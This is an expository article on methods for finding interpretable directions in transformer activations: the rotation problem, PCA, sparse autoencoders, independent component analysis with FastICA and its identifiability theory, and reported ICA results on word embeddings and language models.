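# ICA, tensor decomposition and Fisher information as ways to find interpretable directions in transformers

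## Why the directions in a transformer's activations are hard to pin down

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To do this, it represents each token in the text as a long vector of numbers, which it updates at every layer. Training, rather than a designer, determines what these numbers represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, and they have spent much of their effort looking for directions in the vector space that have a meaning a person can name, such as "this text is in French".

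The standard tool for finding interpretable directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the transformer's activation vectors. Independent component analysis, tensor decomposition and Fisher information offer other ways to search. All of these methods have the same problem, which is that the vectors alone do not determine which directions they combine.

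### From activations to next-token probabilities

The vector that a transformer holds for one token at one layer is an activation, h for short. It has d entries, and d is 768 in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that still serves as a test bed. A layer consists of an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

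h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), writes the activation at any depth as the token's initial embedding plus all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step.

After the last layer the model multiplies h by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, 50,257 of them in GPT-2. The product z = W_U h holds one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into the next-token distribution p:

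pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

So a direction in activation space can stand out because the activations vary unusually along it or because a step along it changes p.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give each feature of the input (a property such as its language) a fixed vector aᵢ, and write an activation as a weighted sum x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + …, where xᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. The activation is linear in the feature strengths, but a feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues expect training to favour this format because a network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

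The evidence that concepts correspond to directions is good for some concepts and poor for others. The best-known example is from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) points out that such results depend heavily on the test. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but fewer than 30% in a larger benchmark. The survey also discusses a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when reading black and white stones from its activations, but 99% when distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's. The model did have a linear direction for the stones, but it encoded whose turn they belonged to rather than their color. Other features need more than one dimension, such as the days of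 the week, which language models represent on a circle.

Lee and colleagues conclude that it isn't useful to ask whether features are linear in general. The claim that all features are linear is false, and the claim that some are can't be falsified, because its defenders can exclude any counterexample afterwards. They would instead limit each claim to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish between claiming that a feature can be read linearly from the activation and claiming that the model's later computation uses it. A classifier's accuracy supports only the first claim.

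### The rotation problem

Suppose that the hypothesis does hold for some model and layer. Stack n activations as the rows of a matrix X. The hypothesis then amounts to X = SA, where the k rows of A are the directions and each row of S holds one token's scores on them. Now take any invertible k × k matrix R. Since R⁻¹R is the identity,

X = SA = S(R⁻¹R)A = (SR⁻¹)(RA).

Suppose we factor a matrix of activations as SA, where the k rows of A are directions and S holds the activations' scores along them. For any invertible k × k matrix R, the directions RA and scores SR⁻¹ give exactly the same product, so a good fit cannot show which directions are real. When k = 768, R has about 590,000 entries that can be chosen almost freely, since R only has to be invertible, and collecting more activations does not narrow the choice.

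Two components are enough to see it. Let a₁ be the direction for "cat" and a₂ the direction for "car", with scores s₁ and s₂. Then

s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ = ½(s₁ + s₂)(a₁ + a₂) + ½(s₁ − s₂)(a₁ − a₂).

Elhage and colleagues point out that "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures. Most people would agree, but there is no algebraic reason to treat the two pairs differently.

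Psychologists met the same difficulty in the 1930s, and *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) recounts the dispute. Suppose many students sit a long exam and two factors summarise their answers fairly well. An analyst can rotate the factors until one looks like linguistic ability and the other like mathematical ability, without changing how well they fit the answers. Charles Spearman and others objected that such factors could not be meaningful. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that the objection holds if the factors have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, because all rotations then fit equally well and no statistic of the data can favour one. Real factors need not be Gaussian, and independent component analysis uses their departure from a Gaussian distribution to choose a rotation.

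The model's weights mostly do not single out particular axes in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues consider multiplying every vector in the stream by an invertible matrix M and applying M⁻¹ in the weights that come next. The model behaves identically, but its activations have different coordinates. At the output, for example, W_U h = (W_U M⁻¹)(Mh). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further freedom, which is that subtracting the same vector from every row of W_U shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities p unchanged.

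The hidden layer of an MLP is different because a nonlinear function acts on each of its numbers separately, which gives each axis, or neuron, a special status. Even there, neurons rarely match single concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A change of coordinates also transforms writing vectors and reading vectors differently. Adding a writing vector to an activation strengthens a concept, and taking the activation's inner product with a reading vector measures the concept. If the activation h becomes Mh, a writing vector v becomes Mv, but a reading vector w must become M⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose) to keep the measurement the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) finds that researchers routinely compare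 the two by cosine, since both are lists of d numbers. The cosine is meaningful only after one chooses an inner product, which defines angles, and the linear representation hypothesis does not supply one.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) removes the freedom by requiring the directions to be orthogonal and each to capture as much variance as possible. PCA subtracts the mean activation, computes the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/n, and finds the unit vector v with the largest vᵀCv. Each later component is the unit vector with the largest vᵀCv among those orthogonal to all earlier components. These vectors are the eigenvectors of C, and they are unique up to sign if their eigenvalues all differ.

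A unique answer can still be the wrong one. Suppose the scores for "cat" and "car" are uncorrelated with variance one, and a₁ and a₂ are unit vectors with cosine c > 0 between them. Then C = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ, and a line of algebra gives

C(a₁ + a₂) = (1 + c)(a₁ + a₂) and C(a₁ − a₂) = (1 − c)(a₁ − a₂).

PCA returns exactly the two mixtures. If c = 0, the eigenvalues are equal, and any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane is a valid answer. Yao and colleagues note that the answer also depends on the chosen coordinates. If one axis is stretched, the new principal directions are generally not the stretched versions of the old ones. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, on benchmarks for detecting concepts and for steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour).

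### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

PCA also can never return more than d directions, and models may well store more features than that. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a key reason why the field moved on from PCA.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal, which they call superposition. Their tiny network had to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

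This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of its neighbours. If features are rarely active together, the network can filter most of this out. High-dimensional spaces also have room for far more features than a plane, because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d.

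Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. It predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons appear even though the features do not outnumber the neurons.

An SAE allows for superposition by learning an overcomplete dictionary, one with more directions than the activation has dimensions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

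f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activation into a list f of M scores, with M much larger than d, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder adds up the corresponding columns of W_dec, which are the dictionary's directions, to rebuild the activation as ĥ. In training their SAEs, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, minimise

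‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (the number of non-zero entries in f),

where λ sets the price of each active entry. Their σ passes a score only if it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each entry. Other designs keep only the K largest scores, and early ones penalised the sum of the scores instead of their number.

The second term in the loss distinguishes between rotations by favoring descriptions with fewer active entries. A token that is about cats and not cars has the scores (1, 0) in the original description, with one active entry. In the mixed description its scores are (½, ½), which rebuild the activation equally well but have two active entries. Yao and colleagues state that, in general, a penalty on individual entries reduces the freedom from all invertible matrices to signed permutations, so one can reorder the components and flip their signs but not mix them.

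That is a statement about the loss, but training need not reach the same minimum each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 dictionary entries and were trained on one MLP of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across starts. But in the experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the features that reappear carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features have little individual effect, but they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. Each training run divides those subspaces up differently, so the rotation problem returns within them.

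### What sparse autoencoders cost

Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, is the usual example of the resources SAEs need at scale. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) cite its figures as their reason to look for a lighter method: hundreds of SAEs, tens of millions of learned directions, 4 to 16 billion tokens of training text for each SAE, roughly 20 pebibytes of stored activations and over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Storage alone would stop most groups from working at this scale. Lieberum and colleagues report that the activations for 8 billion tokens, from a single site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, fill about 100 tebibytes.

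Most of that compute goes to training separate SAEs for every layer, site and sparsity setting. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of activations for an SAE with 131,000 directions in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. With their batch size of 4,096, a run of 8 billion tokens takes about a day. A modest laboratory could therefore train one SAE, but not the full set for a new model. Anyone who studies Gemma can download the trained SAEs, and *Gemma Scope 2*, described in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), extends the collection to the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The compute needed is a bigger obstacle for people who work with other models, and Liu and Han observe that public SAEs do not keep pace with new open releases.

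Making an SAE larger does not guarantee a faithful copy of the model's activations either. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million directions for OpenAI's GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

### Other ways to break the tie

Sparsity is only one kind of extra information that can distinguish between rotations. Independent component analysis uses higher-order statistics, beyond variances and correlations, to find directions along which the scores are as far from Gaussian as possible. Tensor decomposition uses a third index, such as the layer or the attention head, and fits one set of components to every slice of the data at once. Fisher-information methods rank directions by how much a small step along each one changes the next-token distribution p. These methods rest mainly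 on Fisher information, which is different from Fisher's linear discriminant, a technique for separating labelled groups.

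## How independent component analysis separates mixed signals

Independent component analysis (ICA) comes from signal processing, where the standard example is the cocktail-party problem. Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain how to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. Recovery is possible if the voices are statistically independent and do not have Gaussian distributions. In a transformer, the d numbers of an activation correspond to the recordings, and the feature scores correspond to the voices.

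### The model

For a single activation x, the ICA model is

x = As = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_k a_k.

The columns aᵢ of the mixing matrix A are the directions, and the entries of s are the scores, which the ICA literature calls sources. In the classical case, k = d and A is invertible, so s = Wx with W = A⁻¹. The columns of A are then writing vectors and the rows of W are the matching reading vectors.

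So far this is the same factorisation that any invertible matrix can scramble. ICA adds the assumption that the sources are independent, which means that their joint distribution is a product:

p(s₁, …, s_k) = p₁(s₁) × … × p_k(s_k).

When scores are independent, knowing one gives no information about the others. This is a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presents ICA as an extension of PCA because PCA can impose independence only up to second order (variances and correlations).

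Even assuming independence, ICA cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the components. x stays the same if a source is doubled and its direction halved, if both change sign, or if the terms are reordered. By convention every source has variance one, which fixes the scale. The sign remains arbitrary, so an analyst has to inspect both the positive and negative ends of every component. The order is also arbitrary, so ICA does not rank its components as PCA does.

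### Centring and whitening

An ICA program first subtracts the mean activation. It then whitens the data by multiplying each centred activation by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix C:

x̃ = C^(−1/2) x = Ãs, with Ã = C^(−1/2) A.

The new coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. Because the sources are also uncorrelated with variance one,

I = E[x̃x̃ᵀ] = Ã E[ssᵀ] Ãᵀ = ÃÃᵀ,

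so the unknown matrix Ã must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. For GPT-2 Small, this leaves about 295,000 of the 590,000 unknowns. Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem. It cannot solve the other half, because white data stay white under every rotation. They also advise dropping directions with very small variance at this stage, which often reduces noise and prevents overfitting.

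### Choosing the rotation

ICA chooses the rotation whose directions are least Gaussian, because these should be the unmixed ones. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian, so a mixture of two sources is usually closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves.

Suppose two independent sources each equal 0 with probability 0.9 and ±√10 with probability 0.05 each. They behave like features that are absent from nine tokens in ten. Each has variance 0.1 × 10 = 1 and fourth moment 0.1 × 100 = 10. Excess kurtosis, which for a variable of mean zero and variance one is the fourth moment minus 3, is therefore 7. Now project the whitened data onto a direction at angle θ from the first source:

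y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ.

The variance of y is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle, so the covariance gives no hint of where the sources lie. Excess kurtosis does depend on the angle. It adds up over independent variables, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its contribution by c⁴, which gives

kurt(y) = 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis of y is 7 along either source, 4.4 at 30 degrees and 3.5 at 45 degrees. At 45 degrees y is non-zero 18.5% of the time instead of 10%, and its typical non-zero magnitude is √5 instead of √10, so its tails are lighter. Over a full turn, excess kurtosis has four maxima, one at each source and one at each source's negative, and in n dimensions it has 2n.

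A few extreme values can dominate an estimate of kurtosis. One token with a score of 100 in a sample of a million raises the estimate by about 100. Liu and Han report that transformer activations contain tokens with exceptionally large norms, so this is a real risk in language models.

### FastICA

FastICA, the most widely used algorithm, usually replaces kurtosis with a more robust measure based on negentropy. The negentropy J(y) is the entropy of a Gaussian variable with the same variance as y, minus the entropy of y. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so J is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, for uncorrelated components of variance one, the mutual information between the components equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies, so making the components as non-Gaussian as possible also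 makes them as independent as possible. In *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, Cardoso (2003) drops the restriction to uncorrelated components and splits mutual information into a term for correlation and a term for non-Gaussianity.

Negentropy is hard to estimate because it requires the whole distribution of y. FastICA maximises an approximation:

J(y) ∝ (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])², with G(u) = log cosh u and y = wᵀx̃.

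Here ν is a standard Gaussian variable and w is a unit vector. For large u, log cosh u grows only like |u|, so the token with a score of 100 now adds about 0.0001 to the average.

The square matters because E[G] can be lower along a true source than for a Gaussian. In the example above, E[G] is 0.247 along a true source, 0.299 at 45 degrees and 0.375 for a Gaussian, so the true directions have the largest gap from the Gaussian value but the smallest E[G]. Liu and Han write the objective as maximizing E[G], which would be correct only for sources with lighter tails than a Gaussian, but the algorithm itself also finds sources with heavier tails.

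FastICA starts from a random w and repeats two steps:

w⁺ = E[x̃ g(wᵀx̃)] − E[g′(wᵀx̃)] w, then w = w⁺/‖w⁺‖.

The function g is tanh, the derivative of G, and the expectations are averages over the sample. At an optimum on the unit sphere, the gradient E[x̃ g(wᵀx̃)] must be parallel to w, and each update is an approximate Newton step towards that condition. The approximation replaces the matrix E[x̃x̃ᵀ g′(wᵀx̃)] with E[g′(wᵀx̃)] times the identity, which is reasonable because the data are white. The update has no step size to tune. In the two-source example, a w that starts 30 degrees from a source is 20 degrees away after one update, 8 after two and less than half a degree after three.

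To find several components, FastICA has to keep the vectors from converging on the same source. It can find them one at a time, subtracting from each new vector its projections onto the earlier ones. It can also update all of them together and then replace the matrix W, whose rows are the vectors, with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W, which makes the rows orthogonal without giving any of them priority. Liu and Han use this parallel version on language models.

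### The identifiability theorem

The search for a rotation that produces independent components has essentially one answer when at most one source is Gaussian. Comon proved that any two solutions then differ only in the order, sign and scale of the components.

*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* bases a short proof on second derivatives. Suppose that s and y = Qs both have independent components with variance one, so that Q is orthogonal. If the components of a vector are independent, its log density is a sum of functions of one variable each, and the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is diagonal at every point. Let dᵢ(sᵢ) be the second derivative of log pᵢ, and let qᵢ be the i-th column of Q. The Hessian of the log density of y is then

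d₁(s₁) q₁q₁ᵀ + d₂(s₂) q₂q₂ᵀ + … + d_k(s_k) q_kq_kᵀ.

If sᵢ changes while the other sources stay fixed, the Hessian changes by a multiple of qᵢqᵢᵀ. The Hessian is diagonal before and after the change, so qᵢqᵢᵀ must be diagonal too, which means qᵢ has a single non-zero entry, equal to ±1. The argument fails if dᵢ is constant, but then log pᵢ is quadratic and the source is Gaussian. With at most one Gaussian source, every column of Q but one must have this form, and orthogonality forces the last column into it too. So Q can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. This argument assumes smooth densities, but a similar one using characteristic functions (Fourier transforms of the distributions) avoids that assumption.

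Comon's own proof used the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) traces the whole theory of ICA back to theorems like this one that characterise the Gaussian distribution, the earliest of which date from the 1930s.

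If two or more sources are Gaussian, ICA can still identify the non-Gaussian ones, but it cannot separate the Gaussian sources from each other because any rotation of them fits the data equally well. Nearly Gaussian sources are a bigger problem in practice, because the theorem assumes that the exact distribution is known. If the two sources in the example had an excess kurtosis of 0.1 instead of 7, the curve would vary only between 0.05 and 0.1, and sampling noise could easily hide its peaks.

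### How well transformer activations fit the model

The theorem guarantees the right directions only if activations are mixtures of the assumed kind. Barez and colleagues doubt the assumptions that the sources are independent and that there are no more sources than dimensions.

If superposition is real, the first assumption is false, and classical ICA, like PCA, can find at most d components. If the five features in the pentagon from Elhage and colleagues' toy network each have the distribution from the worked example, the excess kurtosis of a projection is 2.1 at every angle, because the features' contributions always add up to the same total. The data are clearly non-Gaussian, but kurtosis cannot distinguish one direction from another. In less symmetric arrangements, kurtosis would have maxima, but each projection would still include some interference from other features.

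Independence is also doubtful, since features describe the same text. A feature for French will tend to be active with a feature for the word "le" and rarely with one for Korean. An example from Hyvärinen and Oja shows how such dependence can mislead ICA. A pair of scores takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. The scores are uncorrelated but not independent, because exactly one of them is active at a time. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees puts them at the corners of a square aligned with the axes, so the two new coordinates are independent. ICA would therefore return these coordinates, which are mixtures of the original scores, instead of the scores themselves.

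*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies a weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, under which one score may affect the spread of another but not its expected value. The directions can still be unique, but non-Gaussian sources no longer guarantee it. In the four-point example, the original and rotated coordinates are both non-Gaussian and both satisfy the condition, so it cannot distinguish between them.

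The assumption of linear mixing has better support, at least in part. The residual stream is a running sum of the outputs of whole modules, but ICA requires each concept to contribute a fixed vector multiplied by a score. The circular representation of weekdays does not fit ICA's model, because each of its two coordinates nearly determines the other and no rotation makes them independent.

ICA also uses the same matrix A for every token at a layer. If a concept has one direction in source code and another in ordinary prose, ICA has to represent it as two components or as one component with a direction between the two. Barez and colleagues object to PCA because much of the interesting information depends on the region of activation space or on the context. The objection also applies to ICA, since it too fits a single linear map to all the data.

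### Overcomplete ICA and independent subspaces

Overcomplete ICA keeps the equation x = As but allows more sources than dimensions. The rule of at most one Gaussian source then no longer determines whether the directions are unique. Wang and Seigal (2024) give an exact condition for uniqueness in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. For mixing matrices without special structure, uniqueness depends on the numbers of sources and observed dimensions. They base an algorithm on this result and apply it to synthetic data and two real datasets.

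The matrix A no longer has an inverse, so we cannot compute the scores as Wx even if we know every direction exactly. Infinitely many score vectors produce the same activation, and choosing among them requires a further assumption, such as sparsity, which SAEs also use. Whitening also no longer reduces the search to a rotation.

Overcomplete ICA may also need statistics that are very hard to estimate. Kurtosis is the fourth in a series of statistics called cumulants, and the fourth-order cumulants of all the coordinates together form a tensor that ICA can decompose. For the five symmetric sources on the pentagon, the lowest cumulant that varies with the angle is the tenth. Estimating it means averaging tenth powers, so a few extreme tokens would determine the result.

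Independent subspace analysis gives up independence between individual scores instead. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) credits the idea to Cardoso and writes the model as

x = A(s₁, …, s_m)ᵀ,

where each sᵢ is now a vector. Different vectors are independent of one another, but the scores within a vector can depend on each other in any way. The circle of weekdays fits this model as a single two-dimensional block.

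However, the rotation problem returns inside each block, because any invertible change of coordinates within a block leaves the blocks independent. For a two-dimensional block, the method identifies a plane but no particular pair of directions in it. The analyst then has to interpret the plane as a whole or find another reason to prefer certain axes. The analyst also has to choose the block sizes or estimate them from the data.

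### The dispute over independence and sparsity

Brain researchers have used ICA since the 1990s to split functional MRI scans into patterns of activity, and they have argued over why it works. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) tested FastICA and Infomax, an ICA algorithm that maximises the entropy of a small network's outputs. They concluded that both succeed because the brain patterns are sparse, meaning each is active in only a small part of the image.

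Their simulations used two artificial images of 100 × 100 points, each with a rectangle of raised activity on a noisy background. The algorithms received two mixtures of these images. Shifting one rectangle changed how much the two overlapped, which changed how dependent the images were. When the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of their images, both algorithms failed to separate one pair of independent images, but succeeded after a shift removed the overlap and made the images dependent. When the rectangles covered 4% and 5%, both algorithms separated the images at every overlap.

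They also scanned three people who watched two flashing checkerboard wedges on a disk. At one angle between the wedges, the brain patterns should have been independent within the brain region that responds to the disk, but that angle gave little or no advantage. Including more of the brain in the analysis, which made the active areas a smaller share of the analyzed area, improved the results in most cases.

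In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied that the simulations had confounded sparsity with the shape of the source distribution. In ICA, a source is the whole image, including both the rectangle and the background. For the medium and large rectangles, its distribution has two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero. The tested versions of FastICA and Infomax work best on sources with one peak and heavy tails, so they should be expected to fail on these images.

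Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulations with independent sources throughout. They added a very large rectangle, a version of Infomax for light-tailed sources, and ICA-EBM, an algorithm that handles both light-tailed and heavy-tailed sources. The table shows the separation error on a scale from 0 to 1, where values below 0.1 are good.

| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, heavy tails | Infomax, light tails | ICA-EBM |
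|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

FastICA and the usual Infomax did best on the very large rectangle, which is the least sparse case by the definition that Daubechies and colleagues used. This is good evidence that the algorithms do not need a small active area. But whether this case counts as sparse depends on where one puts zero. When activity fills almost the whole image, little background remains, so after centring most scores are small and a few are large. Calhoun and colleagues themselves point out that the measure of sparsity changes with the choice of origin.

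Their reply leaves part of the original argument unanswered. The sources in their new simulations were all independent, so the simulations do not show how the algorithms handle dependent sources. They accept that ICA can sometimes separate dependent sources and say that specialists already knew this. They did not repeat the experiment with the wedges.

FastICA can find sparse features even when they are not independent, which matters for its use on transformers. Consider two features that never occur together, each active on a fraction p of tokens with a random sign and a fixed strength. The excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3 along either feature and 1/(2p) − 3 along the equal mixtures halfway between them. At p = 5% these values are 17 and 7, so a search for high kurtosis finds the features despite their dependence. The mixtures are less Gaussian than the features only when p exceeds 25%, and at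 50% they are the independent coordinates of the four-point example. Hyvärinen and Oja note more generally that when the ICA model does not hold, the algorithm still returns the most non-Gaussian directions. A FastICA component of a language model is therefore safer to read as a direction with unusually heavy tails than as an independent source.

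## What ICA finds in language models

Researchers applied ICA to word embeddings before they applied it to transformers. A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, whatever the context, so an analyst can easily inspect a component by listing the words that score highest on it and looking for what they have in common.

### Word embeddings

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) ran FastICA on 300-dimensional embeddings of English words. The top words on a component usually shared a topic. For example, one component had "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" near the top, and another had "cars" and "ferrari". The word "ferrari" also scored highly on a component for Italian things.

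To measure this, they used a word intrusion test, which adds an unrelated word to a component's top five words and checks how far it stands out. The score is a ratio of distances between word vectors, and a higher score means that the top words belong together more clearly. ICA scored 1.57, varimax (an older rotation method from factor analysis) 1.26 and PCA 1.13. All the methods started from whitened data, so their components differed only by a rotation, and the choice of rotation accounts for the whole difference in scores.

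Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, then used translated words to match the components. Components for first names, ships, plants and meals appeared in all seven. The match looked weaker in a translation test, where the ICA components picked the right translation for 19% of words, compared with 1% for PCA and 85% for a mapping trained on pairs of translated words. On a second set of embeddings, whose makers had already aligned the languages, ICA reached 43% and the trained mapping 79%.

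Yamagiwa and colleagues scrambled each language's vectors with a random rotation and rescaling before applying ICA, and its accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy of a trained mapping that could only rotate the vectors fell from 85% to 19%. In theory, ICA should be robust to this scrambling because whitening removes every linear change of coordinates except a rotation, and ICA then determines the rotation from the data.

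In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) fitted 512 ICA components to 512-dimensional word embeddings trained mostly on news and parliamentary proceedings. They then ran an intrusion test, in which annotators saw the four most extreme words at one end of a component, plus an intruder from another component, and had to pick the intruder. The annotators were right 42% of the time for ICA components and 31% for the original embedding dimensions, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test, GPT-3.5 found the intruder for 46% of the ends of the ICA components, 28% of the ends of the original dimensions and 27% of the ends of the PCA components.

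Most components have a meaning at only one end, which helps explain the low score of 42%. Musil and Mareček assigned each word to the component on which it had its largest value, and for about 70% of components, more than 70% of these words were at the same end. If annotators always found the intruder at a meaningful end and guessed otherwise, a score of 42% would imply that a little over half of the components have a meaningful end.

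The components also recurred across runs. When Musil and Mareček ran ICA twice on the same embeddings, a large proportion of the components from one run correlated strongly with exactly one component from the other. Some components were very specific to the training text, such as one that grouped the surnames of famous people called David.

### ICA as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

Transformer activations depend on context, so ICA's success with word embeddings may not carry over to them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of SAEs on language models, compared SAE features with baselines that included ICA components, PCA components, random directions and individual activation coordinates. The study used Pythia-70M, a small model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

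They automatically rated the interpretability of 150 directions per method. For each direction, they took 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and found the 20 with the highest scores. GPT-4 read five of these and wrote an explanation, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the direction's score on every token of ten other fragments, five high-scoring and five random. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was the direction's interpretability score.

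Barez and colleagues accurately cite this study as finding no gain in interpretability from ICA over SAEs, but their summary understates ICA's performance, which was the best of the alternatives to the SAE. The SAE had a large lead in the early layers, but by layer 4 the two were about equal, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the baselines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may partly explain the decline, because features in late layers are often best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see.

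The comparison was uneven in two ways. Because ICA converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues gave it only about 4 million activations from the residual stream, while PCA received as many as the SAEs. SAE features also have a threshold that filters out weak interference, which ICA components lack. To test the effect of the threshold, they kept only the largest ICA and PCA scores on each token, and found that it explained at most a small part of the SAE's lead.

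They also suggested why ICA did relatively well. By the central limit theorem, interference from many other features should be roughly Gaussian, so activations along a real feature's direction should stand out by their heavy tails. However, the supporting correlation between kurtosis and interpretability across SAE features is weak (0.24 in their text, 0.15 in their table).

### Getting FastICA to converge on activations

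Liu and Han argue that the 2023 baseline underestimated ICA because it used a standard FastICA program that works poorly on transformer activations. They applied their own workflow, ICA Lens (June 2026), to GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they sampled a million residual-stream activations from the Pile, a public text collection, and ran the parallel version of FastICA on a GPU.

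FastICA updates its vectors until their directions stop changing. The usual measure of change for one component is 1 − |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between its vector before and after an update. Under the standard rule, a fit counts as converged only if this number is below a threshold for every component, so a single component that keeps oscillating makes the whole layer fail. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, every vector must turn by less than one degree in an update.

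Liu and Han made three changes. The first is row normalisation, which divides each activation by its length before centring and whitening:

h̃ = h/‖h‖.

This stops a few tokens with very long activations from dominating the statistics. Second, if a fit fails the standard rule, they still accept it when at least 95% of the components meet the threshold, and they flag the rest as unstable. In GPT-2 Small, up to 38 of the 768 components can be unstable under this fallback rule. Third, if a layer fails both rules, they halve the number of components and fit again, stopping at 16.

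The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed before any reduction in the number of components.

| Activations | Raw, standard rule | Normalised, standard rule | Raw, with fallback | Normalised, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

At a million activations, the two changes together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut the total number of iterations by 21.5%. The gain depends heavily on the sample, though. At 100,000 activations, normalisation made no difference to the number of accepted layers, and most of the improvement at a million comes from the poor results on raw data at that size.

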